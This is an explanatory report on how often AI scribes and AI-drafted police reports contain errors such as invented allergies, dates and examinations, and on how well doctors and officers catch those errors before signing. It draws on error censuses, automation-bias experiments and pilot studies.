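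Some police products already question the officer before drafting a report, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, so the wording of the questions matters. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime, and some then answered a chatbot's questions, five of which were misleading. The chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition. In one exchange, it confirmed a participant's mistaken belief that the robbers had arrived by car and explained why the detail mattered. The researchers designed the questions to mislead. A police supplier would not do that on purpose, but its tool could mislead an officer by accident if it asked "What colour was the car?" when there was no car. An open question such as "What happened next?" carries much less risk.

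## How often the drafts are wrong, and in what ways

Gaps in a signer's memory matter only if the draft contains errors that the signer could otherwise catch. Published error rates for AI scribes range from about 1% of sentences to 70% of drafts. Some of that variation reflects real differences between products, but much of it comes from what researchers counted and who did the counting.

### A census of three scribes

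Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through each of three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. One scribe received transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats. The other two received replayed audio and produced one note per consultation. This yielded 565 notes.

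A language model then searched every note twelve times, eleven times each for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and set aside those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, read each note with its full transcript and tried to refute each remaining error. After a third model settled disagreements, 618 findings remained.

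At least one of them appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The researchers' own scripts did not inflate this figure, since the rate without them was higher, at 150 of 408 notes, or 36.8%. The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products because they received the consultations in different forms.

The 618 findings include repeats because two searches could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors, although another way of grouping them gave between 352 and 529.

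Two doctors checked samples of the findings. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in it, upheld all 12 she saw. But the researchers had mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the doctors judged all of those genuine errors too. The models may have thrown out many real errors, or doctors may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake, in which case their approval of the findings means less. Because the doctors rejected only one of the 46 items, we can't tell which explanation is right. Fox and colleagues also work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, though they published their prompts and all 618 findings for others to check.

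### The largest groups of errors

The five largest groups account for more than half of the findings.

| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | A patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | The recording of a patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
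| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | A clinician suggests gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice that followed |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | A patient says the pain started "yesterday", and the note prints "August 9, 2026" |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | 13 | A clinician on the telephone says they cannot examine the patient, but the note has an examination section |

All the missing diagnoses came from one scribe, in both of its note formats, so they probably reflect how that product lays out a note. The allergy and medication errors came from all three scribes.

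The invented identities and dates might be less common in a clinic, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record. A scribe built into a clinic's system would often have the patient's name and sex, and it would also have the date of the visit, so it could work out what "yesterday" meant. Excluding the invented identities lowers the share of notes with an error to 27.3%, and excluding the dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. Neither figure predicts the error rate in a clinic, because a record might prevent only some of these errors or might introduce others.

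The way the software handled missing information could carry over to clinics. When the audio left a gap, the notes in these groups contained a specific detail where a human transcriptionist would have left a blank. The software also filled in facts that a patient record may not supply. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so a falsely recorded allergy could cause someone to withhold it.

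One of the smaller groups of errors is plans that the notes recorded as done. One clinician asked a patient to arrange a heart tracing with reception, and the note recorded it as performed at the clinic that day. Another clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. Fox and colleagues found 46 such errors and graded 44 of them critical, meaning they could plausibly change someone's care or safety.

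Of the 617 findings with a severity grade, 476 were graded critical. The models had already discarded most of the minor errors, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of all scribe errors are dangerous.

### The same notes under a stricter and a looser standard

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the count depended on their instructions to the models. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge the candidates again. They had originally told it to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. This time they asked it to apply the standard of an informal reviewer about to sign the note, and to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same.

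| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had upheld and added 889 more. Many of the extra errors depended on what a reviewer thinks worth correcting, rather than being hallucinations that the strict panel had missed. For example, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

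Neither standard gives the true error rate. If a doctor sees twenty patients in a day and these rates apply, five or six of the drafts contain an error by the strict standard and about nineteen by the lenient one. The lenient standard is closer to what health services ask of signers, since they expect clinicians to correct a note before filing it, not just check it for indefensible errors. A doctor who fully followed that advice would change almost every draft and would have to find the few serious errors among many small ones.

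A low advertised error rate may therefore reflect a good product or a lenient definition of an error. Fox and colleagues advise buyers to ask how the supplier measured it.

The strict standard excluded a larger share of possible omissions than of possible fabrications, which are less a matter of judgement. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications, but only 6.1% of the 1,284 from the search for omissions. At the same rate, it would have confirmed about 315 omissions from that search instead of 78. The search may also have missed some omissions, because language models are worse at detecting missing content than false content.

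The count is also low because the panel rejected some proposed omissions when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This was the reason for ten of the 40 rejections sampled. Rejecting them is reasonable if a later reader will go through the whole note, but less so if a doctor in a hurry checks only the allergy section and finds it empty.

The unit of counting matters as much as the standard. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose work Fox and colleagues summarise, had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences of notes written by language models, and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. That sounds far better than one note in three. But if a note has 30 sentences and errors fall on them independently, the chance that it contains at least one is

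1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 = 36%

Errors tend to cluster in certain notes, so the true share of notes with an error would probably be lower. Still, an error rate per sentence and an error rate per note can describe much the same performance.

### When people look for the errors

Most of the errors that human reviewers report are omissions. Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes using recordings of eleven real outpatient visits, which a senior physician edited into clear scripts. Trainee doctors read the doctor's lines and researchers read the patient's while one of the scribes ran. The trainees then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per draft. At least one error appeared in 31 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one product and 54% of those from the other, compared with 23% of the findings in the census.

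These reviewers were well placed to notice gaps because they had just read the conversation aloud. The scribes also had an easier task than usual, since people reading from a script interrupt each other less and speak in fuller sentences than worried patients do. The study is therefore better evidence that omissions are common than it is of how many a clinic should expect.

In 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe in real visits for two months. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked the doctors to rate drafts of their own notes, and they rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts. The doctors reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and information from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They had no concerns about 68%.

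The doctors also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error rated 4 or 5. One wrongly stated that a patient should continue their current dose of metformin, much like the error in Dr Amin's draft. Another told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. At that rate, about 400 of all the drafts in the pilot would have contained an error this serious. The sample wasn't random, though. The doctors had volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for.

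The figure for omissions has a more basic problem because it depends on doctors' memories. Taylor and colleagues asked whether the draft left out anything the doctor would have included if they had written the note themselves, and a doctor can answer yes only if they remember the missing fact. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit and a quarter came more than 21 hours after, by which time doctors would have forgotten some of what their patients had said.

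Suppose, for simplicity, that each affected draft had one omission and that doctors remembered half of the missing facts. The true share of drafts with an omission would then be

18% / 0.5 = 36%

If they remembered only a third, it would be 54%. Nobody knows the right divisor, because the researchers did not compare the drafts with recordings. Doctors could also have overlooked fabrications, but those were on the screen in front of them.

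Fox and colleagues report omissions in 15.4% of the notes in their census, close to the 18% at Davis. This agreement is not very reassuring because both figures are probably too low, for unrelated reasons. The Davis doctors could not count omitted details that they had forgotten themselves, and the models in the census discarded any omission for which they could produce a justification.

Error rates are far lower when they rely on doctors to report the errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, sent through a scribe's app. Across 50,123 visits, the doctors commented on 467 notes, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent no comments, and one sent 151. One sleep specialist complained so often that sleep medicine problems became the second-largest category.

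Dai and colleagues warn against treating these comments as an error count, because a doctor may correct an error without reporting it. A hospital that counted errors this way would conclude that its scribe was almost always right. The comments are more useful for learning what goes wrong. Among those about safety, the largest category (18.5%) concerned medication names, doses and instructions. This was also the largest group in the census.

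### The notes that doctors wrote before

Medical notes written without AI also differ from what happened in the visit, so high error rates in AI drafts don't show that AI has made medical records worse. Three American studies compared notes written without AI to recordings or direct observation of visits.

In the first, led by Saul Weiner, actors made unannounced visits to 36 doctors and secretly recorded the conversations. Each actor played one of four cases. Across 105 visits, the doctors left 455 findings out of their notes and documented another 181 falsely, an average of 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false entries per visit.

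A different team studied real patients who knew they were being recorded. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared transcripts of 49 visits to Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes, which the clinicians wrote without scribes. Only 15 of the notes fully covered the medical issues that the patient had raised. For social and psychological issues, 45 notes fully covered those the clinician raised, but only 22 fully covered those the patient raised. This fits the concern that the information patients volunteer is the most easily lost.

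Nearly half of the notes also contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Weiner and colleagues suspect that this information came from templates, which can fill a note with standard examination findings or an old medication list before the clinician types anything.

The third study examined exactly this kind of text. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues sent observers to follow nine trainee doctors through 180 visits in two emergency departments. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time. The researchers focused on two parts of each note: the review of systems, which lists the body systems the doctor asked about, and the physical examination.

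Recordings confirmed 38.5% of the body systems that the notes listed as reviewed, and observers confirmed 53.2% of the examinations that they could have seen. Much of the shortfall in body systems came from the stock phrase that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered 14 systems. When they ignored the phrase, recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems listed.

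The unsupported entries were mostly in places where they mattered less. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers confirmed 52 of 55 recorded examinations of that area, but only 6 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. American insurers had long tied payment to the length of these sections, which gave doctors a reason to fill them in.

Berdahl and colleagues conclude that some documentation may not represent what doctors did. The university's press office went further than the evidence with its headline, *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*. The study covered two sections that are especially prone to automatic text, and observers may have missed some examinations that took place.

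### Why the rates don't line up

The 38.5% and 53.2% figures can't be meaningfully compared with the 31.3% from the census because the studies counted such different things.

| Study | Checked the note against | Counted as an error | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Transcript | Any error that survived attempts to refute it | Note |
| Biro and colleagues | Scripted visit the reviewer had just read aloud | Anything a trainee flagged | Draft |
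| Taylor and colleagues | The doctor's memory | Anything the doctor noticed and thought wrong or missing | Draft |
| Saul Weiner's team | Secret recording | Findings left out or documented falsely | Finding |
| Weiner and colleagues | Transcript | Issues not fully covered, and statements with no support | Note |
| Berdahl and colleagues | Audio and observers | Body systems listed without evidence of a question or examination | Body system |

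The Veterans Affairs reviewers expected a thorough note to cover all the issues that mattered to the patient. The census panel would have rejected many of those omissions as unimportant or as reasonable choices. The comparison can also be unfair to doctors, because a clinician who records a swollen ankle without mentioning it aloud has made a correct entry that no transcript supports. But it can also favor doctors, because they sign a finished note, while most of the AI figures describe drafts that nobody has corrected yet.

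A fairer test has people and AI scribes document the same cases. In the largest such study that Fox and colleagues describe, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standardised primary care cases. Thirty raters graded the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. In a scribe company's own study, 31% of its product's notes contained hallucinations, compared with 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits.

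However, Reddy and colleagues measured quality and did not produce a verified list of errors. They used a modified version of a scale that can be unreliable. In an earlier study, two people used the original scale on the same 220 emergency department notes, and their scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The evidence therefore somewhat favours human notes, but we can't tell from it how many more serious errors AI drafts contain than human notes do.

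For sign-off, the origin of an error can matter even when the error rates are similar. A doctor who inserts "lungs clear" from a template usually knows whether they listened to the patient's chest, so they could have avoided the error by being more careful. But when an AI draft says the patient's mother had breast cancer, the doctor may not know whether the patient said mother or grandmother, and may need the recording to check.

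### Police reports that seemed less accurate

Nobody has published a comparable count of errors in AI-drafted police reports. The closest evidence is the experiment with 92 senior officers, who could not tell which of 80 reports an officer had written with Draft One. They also graded the reports, producing 354 sets of ratings. Adams and his co-authors found no reliable difference in overall quality, but the officers rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (P = .038). The ACLU quotes Adams as saying that the effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

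The officers did not know which reports involved AI, so prejudice against the technology can't easily explain the result. They rated the AI reports lower on all six dimensions tested, although only the difference in accuracy is reported as significant on its own. The six lower ratings are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because a reader who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several dimensions at once.

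The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how well it matched the video. A report may lose marks for being wordy or vague, and the AI-assisted reports were objectively harder to read. But a fluent but false detail, such as "into his waistband" instead of "toward his waistband", might lose none. Despite the lower ratings, the officers approved about 22% of the reports in both groups.

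### Errors that memory could expose

The census allows a rough estimate of how many errors a signer could catch from memory. Fox and colleagues sorted 563 of their findings into seventeen groups, which the table below arranges by what a signer without the recording would need in order to notice the error.

| What the signer would need | Examples | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge or the patient's record | Wrong name or sex, examination by telephone, a temperature of 13.7°C | 148 | 26% |
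| Memory of their own decisions, advice or actions | Missing diagnosis, test recorded as done, splint the clinician had ruled out | 156 | 28% |
| Memory of particular facts, mostly from the patient | Allergies, medication, symptoms, dates, family history | 259 | 46% |

A careful reader could catch most errors of the first kind without remembering the conversation. These errors are also the most likely to disappear as scribes gain access to patient records, and a larger share of those that remain would then be harder for signers to catch.

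Reviewers who took part in the consultation are most likely to catch the second kind of error. A clinician who has just diagnosed gastroenteritis will probably notice that the note gives no diagnosis, and one who asked a patient to book a heart tracing will probably remember that the clinic hasn't done it. The patient's other records can also help, since they won't contain a result for a test that nobody performed. But some notes in the census left out an instruction to stay off work, and a doctor could easily miss that omission.

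Facts the patient reports are harder to check from memory. One note recorded a diabetes blood test as 7.0% when the patient had remembered it as about 7.7%. Other notes said that symptoms disturbed the patient's sleep, which nobody had mentioned, or attributed the grandmother's cancer to the mother. These errors are all plausible enough to pass, and an answer about allergies that the note omits is even harder to catch.

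The boundaries are rough. The medication group includes some doses that the clinician chose and might remember, and the counts include repeated findings. If anything, the last share is probably too low, because the strict panel rejected many omissions, and most omissions of what a patient said would belong in that group.

The recording would settle nearly all of these cases. One exception is the patient with chest pain, whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. The audio could show only that the note had no basis for an aspirin allergy. To learn what the patient said, someone would have to rely on the clinician's memory or ask the patient again.

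## What reviewers catch and what they let through

Dr Amin's draft describes a physical examination during a telephone call. Anyone who reads the draft closely could notice this, but the signer may not read it that closely. The *catch rate*, the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer corrects before signing, depends on attention as well as memory. Long before software wrote medical notes, psychologists were measuring how people's attention to automated systems fades.

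### Why people check reliable machines less

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an experiment in which volunteers ran a simple flight simulation. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the system failed to correct a fault, and the volunteers had to notice. Those whose system's reliability stayed constant missed far more of these failures than those whose system kept switching between high and low reliability. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures, so the failures were easy enough to see.

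In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competing demands on attention. They found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior doctors are immune, or that a reminder to check carefully will be enough.

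People check reliable systems less partly because checking them rarely turns up an error. Suppose a reviewer takes 20 seconds to check each line of a draft and recognises every error. If one line in 20 is wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every seven minutes. If one line in 200 is wrong, it takes about 67 minutes. Few doctors have an hour to spend on finding one mistake, especially when patients are waiting.

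Checking less is sensible up to a point. A doctor who skims the headings and rereads every dose uses limited time well. But signers get little feedback on whether they are checking too little. A doctor who misses an invented symptom will usually never hear about it and will count the faulty draft as another good one, so missed errors can make the software seem more reliable than it is.

### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

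In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating of how suspicious the breast tissue looked, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80% to about 20%.

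Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still gave incorrect answers on more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. But the drop of 37 percentage points overstates the harm, because it compares their accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with right ones, rather than to their unaided accuracy. If they would have scored 70% unaided, for example, right suggestions would have added about 12 points and wrong ones would have taken away about 25.

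Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on doctors' reliance on AI and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. In one, wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. The evidence of benefit in image reading is stronger. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Doctors can therefore fall for some wrong suggestions and still do better overall with the tool than without it. That is a good argument for using the tool, but it doesn't show how well doctors protect patients when the tool is wrong.

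Doctors sometimes reject a machine's output. Sánchez also describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access must have disregarded much correct advice. A signer who distrusts a draft could likewise replace true statements with false ones.

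Clinicians who sign notes of their own visits have an advantage over the radiologists because they have already formed their own hypotheses about the patient, as Sánchez recommends doing before consulting an AI system. Dr Amin, for example, chose the new metformin dose two hours before the draft gave a different one. This should help doctors check what a draft says about their own decisions, but it helps less with what the patient said. Dr Amin had no prior view on whether Mrs Cole was allergic to penicillin.

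### Four faulty replies among eighteen

Biro, who also led the test of two commercial scribes, has studied how well doctors check text that AI has drafted. The experiment appeared in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 messages of the kind patients send through a clinic's website. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it to the fictitious patient. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

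- a mistake in the name of a medication
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Each error went unaddressed by at least 13 doctors, and the one about the child by 15. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unchanged.

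Some doctors who missed an error had still edited the draft. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four changed something else and left the error in. A hospital that used edits to measure review would have recorded those replies as reviewed.

Forgetting cannot explain these results, because the doctors did not need to remember a conversation. They had the patient's message with the draft, and the rest was medical knowledge that a primary care doctor either has or can look up. A signer in the central case needs the same attention and judgement, but has no practical access to the recording and may have forgotten what the patient said.

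Biro and his co-authors suggest several reasons for the misses. Most of the drafts were sound, which may have lowered the doctors' vigilance. Some doctors may have accepted the draft's diagnosis because it was plausible and stopped considering others, which psychologists call functional fixedness. Others may have been too overworked to check the drafts closely. The experiment could not separate these explanations, and they need different remedies. A lighter workload would help a tired doctor but might do little for one who had already accepted that the child had a stomach bug.

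Nineteen of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, and 15 considered the drafts safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply containing an error. Surveys of how clinicians feel about a tool are therefore a poor guide to how well they check its output.

The catch rate is only a rough figure because it comes from 20 doctors and four errors. It might be higher in a clinic, where doctors may take more care because a real patient will read the reply. But it might also be lower, because errors were unusually common in the experiment, at 22% of drafts. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors reported serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. If doctors become less vigilant as errors become rarer, those at Davis may have checked drafts less carefully than those in the experiment.

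Clinicians in real pilots also seem less willing to send a draft unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. This makes it doubtful that 35% to 45% of faulty replies would go out untouched in practice. It is harder to say how many would go out edited but still wrong, because a corrected diagnosis and a friendlier greeting both count as edits.

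### What clinicians report about their own checking

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Most of these 56 used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries, so the survey covers general chatbots more than AI scribes.

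On average, the regular users said they checked 70.3% of the AI's output line by line before putting it in the record. Almost two thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. 73% worried about factual errors, and users rated their trust in the AI's accuracy at 44 out of 100.

Users who trusted the output more tended to check less of it (correlation −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The link is modest, and with so few users it could be anywhere from quite strong to almost nothing (95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06). Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also see fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust.

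Another of the survey's findings has the same problem. Users who had come across a clinically relevant error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not. Stoiacovici and colleagues think this fits the idea that people become more careful after seeing a system fail. But careful checkers would also find more errors, so the checking could have come first.

Leaving 30% of outputs without a line-by-line check isn't necessarily careless. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users may focus on the documents and passages where they expect mistakes. A translation of a standard leaflet needs less scrutiny than a medication list. The survey had no question about which outputs people skipped, so we can't tell whether they chose well.

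The 70% is also self-reported, and clinicians know they are supposed to check everything. Police officers have misjudged their own use of AI. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams recalls that about half of the officers in his trial of Draft One believed it had saved them time, although the recorded times showed no saving. People may be similarly wrong about how closely they read a report.

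### Hospital summaries with a second reviewer

Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York tried an AI tool on 100 general medicine admissions. The tool turned the clinical notes from a patient's stay into a "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened. According to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review, residents (doctors still in specialist training) edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by doctors. But the attending physicians, the senior doctors who reviewed the notes, flagged more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts.

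A hospital that looked only at the editing would have concluded that the AI summaries were better. The researchers thought the editing might reflect automation bias, in which residents trusted polished text and overlooked its mistakes.

However, the residents could have been equally careful with both kinds of summary. If an AI draft started with four errors and a doctor's draft with two, and residents caught half in each case, the attending physicians would find two errors in the first and one in the second. In that case, residents would be expected to edit the AI summaries more, but they edited them less. Much editing concerns style, though, and an AI draft may need less of that. The attending physicians also rated the AI-originated summaries higher for completeness, which could have justified lighter editing.

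The senior doctors' success in finding errors somewhat supports having a second reviewer. But they were checking summaries of written notes, which stay in the patient's record, and NYU Langone later linked every fact in the summaries to its source note. A senior doctor who countersigns a trainee's account of a conversation, without a recording, has much less to check it against.

### What an unedited note can mean

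The supplier of the scribe in the Davis pilot calculated how much of each draft the doctors had changed. In effect, the measure was

share changed = (words added + words replaced + words deleted) / words in the finished note

The supplier could provide this figure for 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues report a median of 9.0%, and doctors changed nothing in 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%).

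Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, treats the unedited notes as a sign of fading vigilance. Bala, an analyst who writes for a medical billing company, argues that a scribe that was wrong half the time would keep doctors alert, while one that is right 95% of the time encourages them to stop looking. The early monitoring experiments make this plausible, but the editing figures don't establish it, because a doctor may leave a note alone for several reasons:

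- The doctor read it carefully, and it was right.
- The doctor read it carefully but had forgotten the fact that would have exposed an error.
- The doctor noticed a small flaw and decided it wasn't worth fixing.
- The doctor didn't read it.

The first reason could account for all 143 notes. The Davis doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so the pilot produced far more acceptable drafts than unedited ones. If doctors instead left notes unedited for reasons unrelated to quality, such as being in a hurry, about 5.3% of the 143, or seven or eight notes, would have contained a serious error. Taylor and colleagues were still working on how to compare the editing figures with the doctors' ratings, so nobody can yet say which estimate is closer.

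How many unedited notes needed correction also depends on how strictly one defines an error. By the lenient standard in Fox and colleagues' census, 96.5% of notes contained something a reasonable reviewer would correct, and nearly all of the unedited notes would have needed work. Most of the unedited notes would have been fine by the strict standard.

An edited note is no easier to interpret than an unedited one, because the share of words changed doesn't show how much the edits matter. In a finished note of 300 words, correcting a metformin dose from "500" to "1,000" alters 0.3% of the words, and adding "Penicillin: hives and swollen lip" alters 1.7%. A doctor who rewrites two paragraphs in a preferred style might alter 30% without correcting any facts. That doctor would look the most diligent, even though the two smaller edits did more for the patient.

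Doctors at Davis ranged from changing an average of 1.9% of the words to changing 69.3%. The software may suit some specialties less well, since the median was 34.4% for ear, nose and throat notes (based on only 21 notes) and 8.3% for family practice. Ranking doctors by how much they edit would therefore be unfair, and it might encourage pointless rewriting.

Changes over time in one doctor's editing are more useful. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for trends in the share of notes that doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, and Bala recommends that practices look out for a doctor who stops editing altogether. Such a doctor may have grown complacent, or the supplier may have improved the software. A clinic can use the trend to decide whose notes to look at, but someone then has to compare those notes with what happened in the visit.

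### Police reports after an officer's review

Newspaper and magazine headlines can make the police evidence sound more direct than it is. The standfirst of *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) states that studies have found errors entering reports "even when officers review them". The article, published on 1 December, opens with a case that Australia's ABC News reported in October. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman said in it that there had been "no threats or anything like that".

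The error reversed what the woman had said, and few errors could matter more in a domestic violence case. An officer caught it while testing the software on a past case. This shows that Draft One can make such an error and that a person who compares the draft with the footage can find it. It doesn't show how often officers under time pressure would catch one. People can cite only the errors that somebody noticed, so the same caution applies to the absent officer whom Draft One placed at a crime scene near Seattle, an error that Resch presents as a documented hallucination.

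Fradella and White discuss the trial of Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire, which measured how long reports took but not how many mistakes remained in them. Spearing and colleagues came closer to testing review by asking some participants to look for errors in an AI-generated report, but they measured what participants remembered and believed rather than whether participants corrected the text.

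The experiment with 92 senior officers tests a later stage, when a supervisor reads what an officer has already approved. These supervisors gave AI-assisted reports lower accuracy ratings. The ACLU finds this somewhat reassuring and concludes that AI writing does not fool experienced police managers.

Adams and his co-authors are less reassured, because the supervisors approved about 22% of the reports whether or not AI had helped to write them. The supervisors were not lax, since they rejected almost four reports in five, and their approval rate matches earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt in practice. But the weaknesses they noticed in the AI-assisted reports had no visible effect on their decisions. They also rated those reports as less complete, as one would expect when the software works from a transcript and can't describe what the officer saw.

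The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference in approvals. If the 354 ratings were spread evenly, about 89 were of AI-assisted reports, and the experiment could have missed a true gap of up to roughly ten percentage points. Even so, a police department would be unwise to count on supervisors to stop an inaccurate draft, because a supervisor who vaguely senses that a report is less accurate still doesn't know which sentence is wrong.

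Adams's co-panellists on Just Science expect officers to review less carefully over time. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says people are vigilant while a tool is new and complacent once they are used to it. He most fears an officer saying in court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist, worries that officers will skim a report because it reads better than anything they could write. These opinions come from experience rather than measurement, but they agree with what the laboratory studies would predict.

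Adams proposes a different order of work, in which the officer begins with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account, the software turns this into clear prose, and the officer then goes through every sentence. He calls this using the tool from "middle to middle" rather than end to end. The officer would already have thought about what the draft should contain before reading it, an advantage doctors also have with their own decisions. Departments that require only a minimum amount of writing ask for much less. Fradella and White report that officers piloting Draft One in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative. The portal message experiment suggests that people can easily change that much of a text and leave its errors in.

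### How many errors would be left

A simple equation connects the error rate in drafts with the quality of review:

errors remaining = errors present × (1 − catch rate)

As an illustration, take the Davis figure of 5.3 serious errors per 100 notes. No one has measured a catch rate for those notes, so it has to come from elsewhere. Between 25% and 35% of the doctors in the portal message experiment dealt with each error, and the midpoint is 30%. That gives

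5.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 3.7 serious errors per 100 signed notes

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day writes 100 notes in a five-day week, so three or four of them would still contain a serious error. About 280 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot would contain one.

The result depends heavily on the borrowed catch rate. In Zhou and colleagues' study, doctors who reviewed their own dictated notes removed about half of the clinically significant errors that the transcriptionists had left. The last row of the table uses an invented rate for comparison.

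| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Serious errors left per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients | 30% | 3.7 |
| Doctors checking their own dictated notes | 49% | 2.7 |
| An imagined, very thorough reviewer | 90% | 0.5 |

None of these is an estimate of what happened at Davis. For a survey, the doctors there were asked to look for errors, and they found serious ones in 5.3% of drafts. They could therefore recognise those errors, and they may have corrected nearly all of them before signing. But the figure leaves out any serious errors they missed even when asked to look. It also counts each draft only once, though a few contained more than one kind of serious error. Counting each kind separately gives 23 in 356 drafts, or 6.5 per 100.

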